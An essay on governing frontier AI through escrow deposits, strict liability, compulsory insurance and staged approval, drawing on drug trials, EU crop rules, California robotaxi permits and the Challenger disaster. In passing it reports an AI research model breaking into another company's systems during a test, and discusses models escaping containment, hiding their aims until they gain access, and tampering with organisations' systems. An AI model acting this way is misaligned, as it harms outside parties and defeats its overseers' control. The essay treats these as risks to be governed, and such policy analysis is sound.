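#### Escrow for AI agents

Few proposals seem to call explicitly for escrow or bonds for AI, and most of those concern individual AI agents rather than the developers of frontier models. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's operator posts a bond and forfeits it if someone verifies that an authorised run caused harm. The bond caps the operator's liability as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, but there is no cap if the agent exceeds them. This gives operators a good reason to join the scheme and keep to the limits, but little financial reason to prevent harm larger than the bond.

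*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes escrow for tasks where the customer risks only the fee, such as preparing a tax return. A third party holds the fee until someone has checked the work. Escrow is not enough when an agent trades with the customer's savings, because the agent can lose the money before anyone checks the result. For such tasks the paper adds underwriting, in which someone assesses the risk beforehand and reimburses the customer if things go wrong. A frontier model resembles the trading agent, since it can cause harm before the gate at the end of the stage.

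### Harms too large to pay for

After a catastrophe that kills everyone or brings down the legal system, no court can make a developer compensate victims. Neither liability for such a catastrophe nor a deposit lost only afterwards gives the developer any extra reason for caution, so any financial incentive has to take effect earlier.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes to do this through lawsuits over smaller harms. As Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, victims in the United States generally have to prove that a developer was careless, and courts do not treat declining to build a system as a precaution that it should have taken. Weil would apply *strict liability*, which requires no proof of carelessness, and add punitive damages when a smaller harm is linked to a risk too large to insure. In simplified form:

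punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × its cost) / chance of the smaller harm

Suppose a decision carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs $1 billion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a related catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear this expected cost, the court would add $10 billion to the $1 billion in ordinary damages whenever the smaller accident occurred.

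Weil acknowledges that the framework would not work very well if developers expect few small warning accidents. If the chance of one were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer again could not pay. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, so Weil wants the damages to depend on how far the same precautions prevent both.

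In practice, the proposal would need new legislation, because US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil still supports the idea. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a talk in February was to make the case for liability as the central pillar of AI governance. But in a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil writes that liability cannot address the harm done when one company's progress leads its rivals to rush, because courts cannot sensibly make the first company pay for what the rivals then do.

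The economist Robin Hanson made a related proposal in *Foom Liability*, where "foom" means an AI system suddenly becoming very powerful. Hanson expects many near misses, such as an AI that tries and fails to hide its plans, for every extreme disaster. Liability would rise the closer an event came to disaster, so a developer avoiding near misses would also avoid the worst case. Hanson would apply strict liability, as with dynamite or pet tigers, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough.

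Nobody can sue over a near miss that harms nobody. In a clarification quoted under a 2023 reply also titled *Foom Liability*, Hanson says that liability requires an AI to have hurt someone whom the responsible party had a duty to protect. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 might have met this condition because its model broke into another company's systems, but an escape that OpenAI stopped inside its own network would not. An escrow agreement could cover both, since a developer can agree in advance to forfeit part of its deposit for any escape.

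The threat of losing money also gives a developer a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability is likely to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on developers to find them. Perrings's bond, by contrast, encourages investigation, because the deposit stays high while the risks are unknown. A developer that has to prove safety to get its money back has a reason to test, but if a bad result can also cost it money, it has a reason to hide that result. An escrow scheme could reduce this problem by charging much less for incidents that the developer reports promptly than for those that others discover. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

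### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance could extend liability beyond what one developer can pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that frontier developers carry compulsory insurance for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was careless, up to a cap well above what it could be expected to pay from its own funds. Trout thinks a cap much above about $200 billion would reduce activity rather than make developers more careful.

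One reason to make insurance compulsory is that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite cost now, and the insurer sets it using its own estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. Weil makes a similar point and would require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, as anticipated before training and as measured before release. The insurer could then block the next stage, since the developer could not start it without a policy it could afford.

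The *Foom Liability* reply describes what might happen if the most ambitious developers had to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurers at first ask for more than $10 billion for a policy, sell one for $5 billion a year later, and sell several for $3 billion six months after that. In this scenario, progress slows by a year or two and safety research grows. The reply gives this outcome a 10% chance, and gives a 55% chance that developers would find ways around the requirement. These are one writer's guesses, but they point to a real difficulty in defining which research needs insurance without leaving out dangerous work.

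Nuclear operators have had to carry insurance for decades. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each large reactor now has $500 million of private cover, and if the damage exceeds that, all reactor operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, also draws on public money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

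These sums are small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

Trout is more impressed by the nuclear insurers' inspections than by the money they provide. The insurers send engineers to examine plants and give the operators recommendations. One group of plant owners insures its members only if they join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No outside evaluator of a frontier AI company has shown comparable power.

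Trout expects AI insurers to behave like nuclear insurers because they would have to pool their money, which would leave little competition among them and give them more reason to fund shared research. That is plausible, but nuclear insurers inspect plants that change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its model before an insurer has finished studying it. Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation, and expects governments to cover the losses that no insurer can.

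#### What insurers offer and exclude

Many insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In July, they were reportedly preparing to exclude it from coverage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

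Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop frontier models. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This cover is useful for problems like a faulty customer-service chatbot, but it falls far short of catastrophe insurance.

Developers have had trouble finding enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.2% of Trout's $200 billion. Compulsory insurance near that level would currently stop development unless governments provided most of the cover. Trout does not intend to stop development, though supporters of a pause might welcome that result.

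### Liability combined with testing and approval

Liability works poorly if the developer is too optimistic, even when it can pay in full. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines this problem in an economic model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the system is, and both the developer and the regulator see the result.

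Making the developer pay for all harm leads it to make the best choices for society if the two agree about the risk, but not if they disagree. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and create no other benefit. Society estimates a 10% chance of $20 billion in harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer estimates a 2% chance, so it expects to pay $0.4 billion and goes ahead.

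Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by limiting the number of test users and then deciding, from the results, whether to approve wider release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The best number of test users, μ, is

μ = (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)) × κ, up to a maximum of κ

N is the population, κ (kappa) is the number of users at which a test is certain to be informative, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the chance of learning something grows with the number of users. Λ (lambda) is the future benefit of the information divided by the expected net harm of giving the system to one more person now. If κ equals N, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.2, the regulator should allow 1% of the population to take part in the test. A developer that ignored most of the harm and calculated Λ as 0.6 would choose 9%, so the regulator has to limit the test as well as the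 release.

The policy is optimal given the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that misjudges the risk would impose its mistake on everyone. The model also assumes that withdrawing the system ends the harm. If release is irreversible, the test has no value in the model, and the regulator approves or forbids the system at the start. This seriously limits the model's usefulness for published weights or any harm that continues after shutdown.

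Escrow partly avoids the problem of developer optimism. An optimistic developer underestimates its chance of losing the deposit, but it cannot underestimate the cost of tying the money up. The regulator can also base the deposit on its own view of the risk. The developer still makes the final decision, as it does under any price or tax, whereas a hard cap on users takes that decision away.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to combine liability with approval before launch and withdrawal afterwards. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and evidence about which arrives gradually. The best policy uses three cutoffs for the probability that the product is good. For example, a regulator might want the company to abandon the product if that probability falls to 20%, launch it if it reaches 80%, and withdraw it if it later falls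 to 50%.

The best mix of liability and regulation depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If the company captures all the benefit, full liability alone is enough. If others receive a small share, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and add some liability. Without liability, the company would profit from launching even a bad product, so it would test too much, continuing to test a doubtful product in the hope of reaching the approval standard. If others receive a large share, the company has too little reason to pay for tests, so the regulator should drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient.

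Frontier AI resembles the last case in that a good AI model could benefit many people who never pay for it, but the recommendation to drop liability depends on assumptions that suit AI badly. In Henry and colleagues' model, tests before launch harm nobody, whereas OpenAI's research model damaged outsiders during a test. A bad product in their model also does harm at a steady rate until withdrawal, which leaves time to learn from early harm. They had products such as drugs in mind, and their result offers little guidance on a catastrophe that happens all at once.

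### A share of each stage for safety work

Developers can also reduce the chance of harm directly by spending money on safety research. The best-known pledge came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised its new superintelligence alignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not published a schedule or appointed anyone outside the company to check, so outsiders learned of the shortfall mainly from former employees.

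Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it had later. If the company's total tripled each year, the promised amount would have equalled about 2% of it after two years.

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but didn't announce how it would divide the money. In 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. This is closer to a safety budget for each stage because the monitoring grows with exposure. But it covers only current models, and a developer also needs research on the next ones. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

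A rule that gave safety work a fixed share of each stage's revenue would be easy to state. At a 20% share, a stage with $200 million in revenue would provide $40 million. But most of that money would arrive after the developer had already taken the risk. Safety researchers would also depend on sales growth for funding, even if their findings were a reason to slow down.

Funding research from the interest on a deposit avoids this conflict. In the three-stage example, the $2 billion deposit would earn $40 million over six months at 4% a year. Under Perrings's scheme, the interest would pay for public research, and the amount would depend on how much damage the assessor feared instead of how well the product sold.

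## What staged approval has achieved in medicine, agriculture and transport

Rules that tie AI deployment to evidence or money are recent, and some are only proposals, but other industries have worked under binding rules of this kind for years. Regulators of new drugs, genetically modified crops and self-driving cars all require evidence from one stage before they allow the next, and the results have been quite different.

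### First doses in humans

Phase 1, the first stage of human drug testing, usually involves 20 to 100 people and starts with a dose that should be far too low to hurt anyone. Researchers usually take the highest dose that did no harm in animals, convert it to an equivalent human dose, and divide that by at least ten. For example, if the highest harmless dose in rats is 62 mg per kilogram of body weight, they divide by 6.2 to allow for the difference in body size, which gives 10 mg per kilogram. Dividing by ten then gives a starting dose of 1 mg per kilogram.

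If the first group has no serious problems, the next group gets a higher dose. Many trials also use *sentinel dosing*, in which one volunteer gets the drug and another gets a placebo, often a day before the rest of the group. A dangerous dose then harms one person instead of six or eight.

A regulator and an ethics committee approve the plan in advance, including the highest dose and the stopping rules. Doctors and company staff review each group's results before raising the dose. European guidance recommends stopping if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe ones.

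#### Two rules for raising the dose

Many cancer drugs are toxic at useful doses, so their phase 1 trials usually enrol patients rather than healthy volunteers and look for the highest dose that most can tolerate. In the traditional method, the *3+3 design*, doctors give three patients the same dose and count how many have a side effect bad enough to limit treatment. If none do, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves to the next dose only if none of them is affected. If two or more patients are affected, the dose is too high. The dose increases often shrink as the trial goes on, for example from 100% to 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33%.

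If p is the true chance that a dose causes such a side effect, the chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

A dose that affects 10% of patients passes 91% of the time, but one that affects 40% still passes 31% of the time, because six patients are too few to tell the two apart reliably. The design also ignores results from earlier doses.

*Escalation with overdose control*, which the statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998, uses all the results so far. After each patient or group, a statistical model updates its estimate of the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a chosen share of patients (often a third) would have a dose-limiting side effect. Doctors then give the highest dose that satisfies

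P(dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, given all results so far) ≤ α

A common choice for α is 25%. Suppose the model gives a 25% chance that the maximum is below 60 mg and a 50% chance that it is below 90 mg. The next patient gets 60 mg, even though 90 mg is the middle estimate. Setting α at 25% amounts to treating a milligram above the maximum as three times as bad as a milligram below it.

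The cap applies to each dose, so over 20 patients it allows an average of up to five overdoses. Like alpha-investing, it limits the proportion of errors instead of the chance of ever making one. That is defensible for side effects that doctors can usually treat, in patients who may also benefit. But both designs normally find the limit by giving some patients too much, so neither suits a harm that must never happen.

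#### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Within about 90 minutes they began to have a *cytokine storm*, a runaway immune reaction, and all six later developed organ failure. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of several fingers.

The starting dose looked very cautious, but its large safety factor could not make up for a misleading animal test. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram, equivalent to about 16 mg per kilogram in humans, and the trial used 0.1 mg per kilogram, a safety factor of 160. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the receptor through which the drug acts, while the same cells in humans had it.

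A simple calculation would have given a warning. If C is the drug's concentration and K the concentration at which it occupies half of its receptors, the share occupied is

C / (C + K)

At the dose the men received, C was initially about ten times K, so the drug occupied about 91% of the receptors. A dose about 90 times smaller would have occupied only 10%.

Staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes, so they had treated nearly everyone before the first man fell ill. Waiting a day after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five. The regulator shared the company's assumptions and had approved this plan, so outside approval did not prevent the harm.

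A British expert group made 22 recommendations later that year, and European guidance followed in 2007. For high-risk drugs, companies should now also calculate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, and start from the lower figure if the two methods disagree. They should space out the first volunteers' doses to allow time for a reaction to appear. Researchers later restarted trials of the same antibody at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and reported in 2014 that volunteers had tolerated it without a cytokine storm.

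The new rules concentrated on the first dose, but the next disaster involved repeated doses. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. The previous group had taken 20 mg a day without serious problems. This group took 50 mg a day, although much lower doses had probably already blocked the drug's target completely. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. Staff gave the other five their next dose the following morning, before they knew how ill he was. He died, and four of the others also needed hospital treatment for neurological symptoms. In 2017, European regulators extended their guidance to repeated doses and called for a review of all relevant data before each dose increase.

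#### How often phase 1 trials cause serious harm

Such disasters are rare. In a 2015 BMJ paper, Emanuel and colleagues examined 394 of Pfizer's phase 1 trials outside cancer. Among the 11,028 participants who received a study drug, there were no deaths and 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), some of them unrelated to the drug. By the rule of three used for self-driving cars, this gives 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about one in 3,700. The data also come from a single experienced company.

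Cancer trials are more dangerous. In a 2022 study in The Lancet, Chihara and colleagues reviewed phase 1 trials for solid tumours that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Treatment killed 0.7% of the 13,847 patients. Regulators accept this because the patients are already seriously ill and some of their tumours shrink.

The later stages of approval stop most drugs. An industry analysis estimated that about 8% of drugs that entered phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 would win US approval. Most failures occur because a drug does not work well enough, its company no longer wants to pay for it, or it proves unsafe. Still, the high failure rate shows that the process can stop drugs after trials have begun.

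Approval then increases exposure from thousands of people to millions, and trials can miss harms that are rare, slow or hard to distinguish from ordinary illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A study led by the Food and Drug Administration's David Graham estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are so common that doctors could not easily notice the extra ones. Keeping the early stages small had limited harm to volunteers, but it could not limit a slow harm after release.

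### Genetically modified crops and the step-by-step principle

EU Directive 2001/18/EC governs the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment. Its preamble sets out a *step-by-step principle*, under which developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if the evaluation of earlier steps shows that the next one is safe enough for people and the environment.

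A new genetically modified crop typically moves from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to small field plots, larger trials and finally the market. The EU directive on releasing genetically modified organisms does not fix the size of these steps or how much evidence each one needs. National authorities approve field trials and can change, suspend or end them if new information suggests a greater risk. For commercial growing, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the crop, EU governments vote, and the European Commission decides if they cannot agree. A first approval lasts at most ten years, and the company must monitor the crop's effects.

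Britain's farm-scale evaluations show what a larger step can reveal. Between 1999 and 2003, researchers split more than 60 fields for each crop, planting half of each field with a conventional variety and half with one modified to survive a particular weedkiller. The modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds among them, which left less food for some insects and birds. The reverse was true of maize, partly because farmers were using a harsher weedkiller on the conventional crop.

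Small plots could hardly have shown such effects on farmland wildlife. In 2004 the British government opposed growing the beet and rape but accepted the maize under conditions. Bayer then abandoned the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The harm came from how farmers controlled weeds rather than from any toxin in the plants, so a test of the plant alone would have missed it. Testing a new AI model in isolation would likewise miss any harm that comes from how organisations use it.

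#### What the principle has achieved

Europe has reported no major health or environmental disaster from an approved genetically modified crop, but staged approval explains only part of that record. American farmers have grown such crops on a huge scale since 1996 under looser rules, and a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from them were less safe than conventional foods, though it also found that weeds resistant to weedkillers had become a major problem for farmers. If the crops carried little risk to begin with, Europe's good record is weak evidence that staged approval would stop a dangerous one.

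Containment has also failed in early stages, when staged schemes depend on it most. Bayer's experimental LL601 rice was in US field trials until 2001, and in 2006 traces of it turned up in the commercial rice supply. US officials found no danger to health, but export markets closed and Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Researchers also found that pollen from modified grass in Oregon had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. Plants that have already spread may keep reproducing after a regulator ends a trial, and published AI weights pose a similar problem.

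#### Objections from both sides

Plant scientists and seed companies object that good evidence often fails to win approval for the next stage. Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell seed for an insect-resistant maize called 1507 in Europe. The EU's food safety authority repeatedly judged it unlikely to cause harm, but the maize never received approval for European farming. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. For years, the only genetically modified crop that EU farmers grew in any quantity was MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

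Supporters of the technology also object that the rules depend on how breeders make a plant rather than on what it can do. They have had some success with this argument. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

Environmental groups think the gates are too weak, because companies supply most of the safety data and short trials cannot show what happens when a crop covers a whole region for decades. Monitoring after approval has been particularly weak. For MON 810, it relied heavily on questionnaires for farmers, who may notice a failed harvest but are unlikely to notice a slow decline in butterflies. The food safety authority repeatedly criticised the methods.

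The two objections are compatible, because Europe could have demanded too much before approval and learned too little afterwards. Since 2015, national governments have also been able to restrict cultivation on grounds such as farm policy or land use, and 19 of the then 28 member states soon did so in all or part of their territory. Voters may reasonably object to a crop for reasons other than safety, but a developer that expects refusal whatever the evidence has little reason to pay for better evidence.

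### Self-driving cars in California

California requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. The latest rules, announced on 28 April in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. For heavy trucks, 200,000 of the combined million miles must be driven in California, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

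These minimums are too small to show that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car three times as dangerous would have a 57% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. In the first stage, a safety driver also prevents some of the crashes that would reveal a fault.

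The mileage therefore serves mainly to expose obvious problems, and the decision depends more on the company's safety case. The California DMV may bring in outside experts to review the safety case, but does not ask for all the underlying evidence. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it wants a description of how the evidence supports the argument, because the full material can be very large and technical. To grant a commercial permit, the DMV must find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define that phrase, so California has a gate with an outside decision-maker but no risk budget.

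The DMV has also changed which warning signs it asks companies to report. Companies used to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time the self-driving system switched off during a test, even if the driver had taken over as a precaution. The department concluded that these counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. The counts could also make a careful company look bad, since cautious test drivers take over more often. The department now asks for reports of hard braking, cars that get stuck, and system failures that stop the car from driving reliably.

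#### Which changes need new evidence

A company that deploys autonomous vehicles in California must go back to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before making any of seven kinds of change, and must meet new mileage and safety-case requirements. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft from early 2026, called for another 25,000 test miles for most vehicles before changes such as adding a new type of road, adding a new area or raising the speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

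The draft's list did not include ordinary software updates, although an update can change how a car behaves everywhere. Requiring a new permit for each update would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. But leaving updates out means the DMV relies mostly on the company to check whether evidence gathered before an update still applies to the new software.

#### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, passed some regulatory gates and failed others within a few months. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates paid rides, let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150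 at night.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers had designed the car to pull over after some crashes for safety, but in this case doing so made her injuries worse.

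The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. It also found that staff had failed to tell officials about the dragging.

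Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

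The consequences for the company were severe, which gives other operators a strong reason to report accidents fully. But the DMV took 22 days to act, partly because it depended on the company's account of the accident, and an authority can't stop a stage quickly unless it learns of the harm soon after it happens.

#### What the large fleets have shown

Waymo publishes the largest safety record, covering 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares the approximate number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, calculated from the company's percentages.

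| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

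An independent study supports the general result but found a smaller advantage for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

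Part of the advantage may come from cars driving without passengers, when there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the difference. It is harder to answer the objection that Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so a recent update could have made the cars worse without much effect on the overall figures.

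Waymo's record also provides little evidence about its competitors. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles. Without mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. IIHS considers the current data system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

#### Back to an earlier stage

Both safety records also leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

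Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site, so the DMV acted on near misses without waiting for injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that corrective measures had already been tried and that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year.

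The company can still operate on city streets and keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. To carry passengers on freeways again, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. A gate should work this way when a problem is confined to one setting, because the authority can send that part of the operation back a stage without ending the rest. The case also shows that evidence from one setting may not transfer to another, since hundreds of millions of miles on city streets did not establish that the cars would recognise a closed freeway lane.

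Self-driving heavy trucks are now starting at the first stage. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test them (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to overturn the rules that allow the tests.

### What kept harm small, and whether AI shares it

Four features explain much of why early stages in these industries have usually caused little harm. Frontier AI has some of these features, but none securely.

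| Feature | Phase 1 drug trials | Modified crops in the EU | Driverless cars in California | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people exposed at first | Yes | Mostly, unless pollen or seed escapes | Partly, since other road users share the risk | Partly, since harm can reach outsiders |
| Harm quick and visible | Usually | Often not | Yes for crashes | Only for some harms |
| Outside authority must approve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
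| Product stays the same between stages | Yes | Yes | No, because software changes | Often no |

Limiting the number of users limits harm only if the harm stays with those users. A phase 1 drug normally affects only the volunteers who agreed to take it. A robotaxi can hurt pedestrians who never agreed to take part in a trial, but one car can hurt only the people near it. An AI model can harm people far from any user, as OpenAI's research model did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. For such a model, limiting permissions and network access does more to control exposure than limiting the number of users.

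The TGN1412 trial had all four features and still injured every man who received the drug. The harm took about an hour to appear, but staff started a new infusion every ten minutes. Each increase in exposure therefore has to wait at least as long as the harm would take to appear. A day of monitored use may be enough to reveal that an AI model deletes files. Vioxx is the better comparison for a model that gives subtly bad advice, or hides its aims until it has more access, because even months could pass without any sign of harm.

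Copies of the same software also fail in the same way. Drug reactions vary between patients, but a flaw in a model can affect every user under the same conditions. After the California order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets because it could not assume that the fault was local. Identical copies are easier to repair, though, if the developer can update them all at once.

Regulators largely lack the authority to refuse AI deployments. A drug company cannot start a human trial solely on its own executives' judgment of the evidence, whereas frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to deploy. The US restriction on Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a government can intervene, but it came three days after the public release. An AI regulator would also need its own expertise and direct access to information about incidents. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistakes of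 the officials who approved the TGN1412 trial and those who relied on Cruise's account of an incident.

The hardest difference to remove may be that AI products keep changing. If a drug company alters a molecule, it generally has a new drug and must begin again with a small trial, however safe the old drug was. Frontier developers test each new model but often shorten or skip the stages of limited use. Under medicine's rule, the Glasswing partners' experience with Mythos Preview would not have counted for Fable 5, which would have needed its own period of restricted use first. New models arrive every few months, so a full set of stages for each could take longer than the model stays in use. Developers would then have to release fewer models or find evidence that carries over from one to the next.

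## How staged schemes drift toward larger risks

A developer that cannot put every new model through every stage is under pressure to accept weaker evidence. It can lower its standard a little at a time, so that the accepted risk rises without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Anthropic's published risk ratings have risen at least twice. In April 2026 it called the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. By then its staff were heavily using a model more capable than Mythos 5.

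A company should raise its risk rating after such incidents. But Anthropic kept using the stronger model after raising its rating, so it also accepted more risk.

### Survival taken for proof

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets, but hot gas had burned through. NASA had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, describes how officials came to treat the damage as reassuring.

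On a space shuttle flight a year before the Challenger disaster, gas eroded an O-ring seal to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when testers cut it one full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers add a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they have not foreseen. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA's engineers had not designed the rings to erode, and nobody understood why some flights damaged them more than others, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

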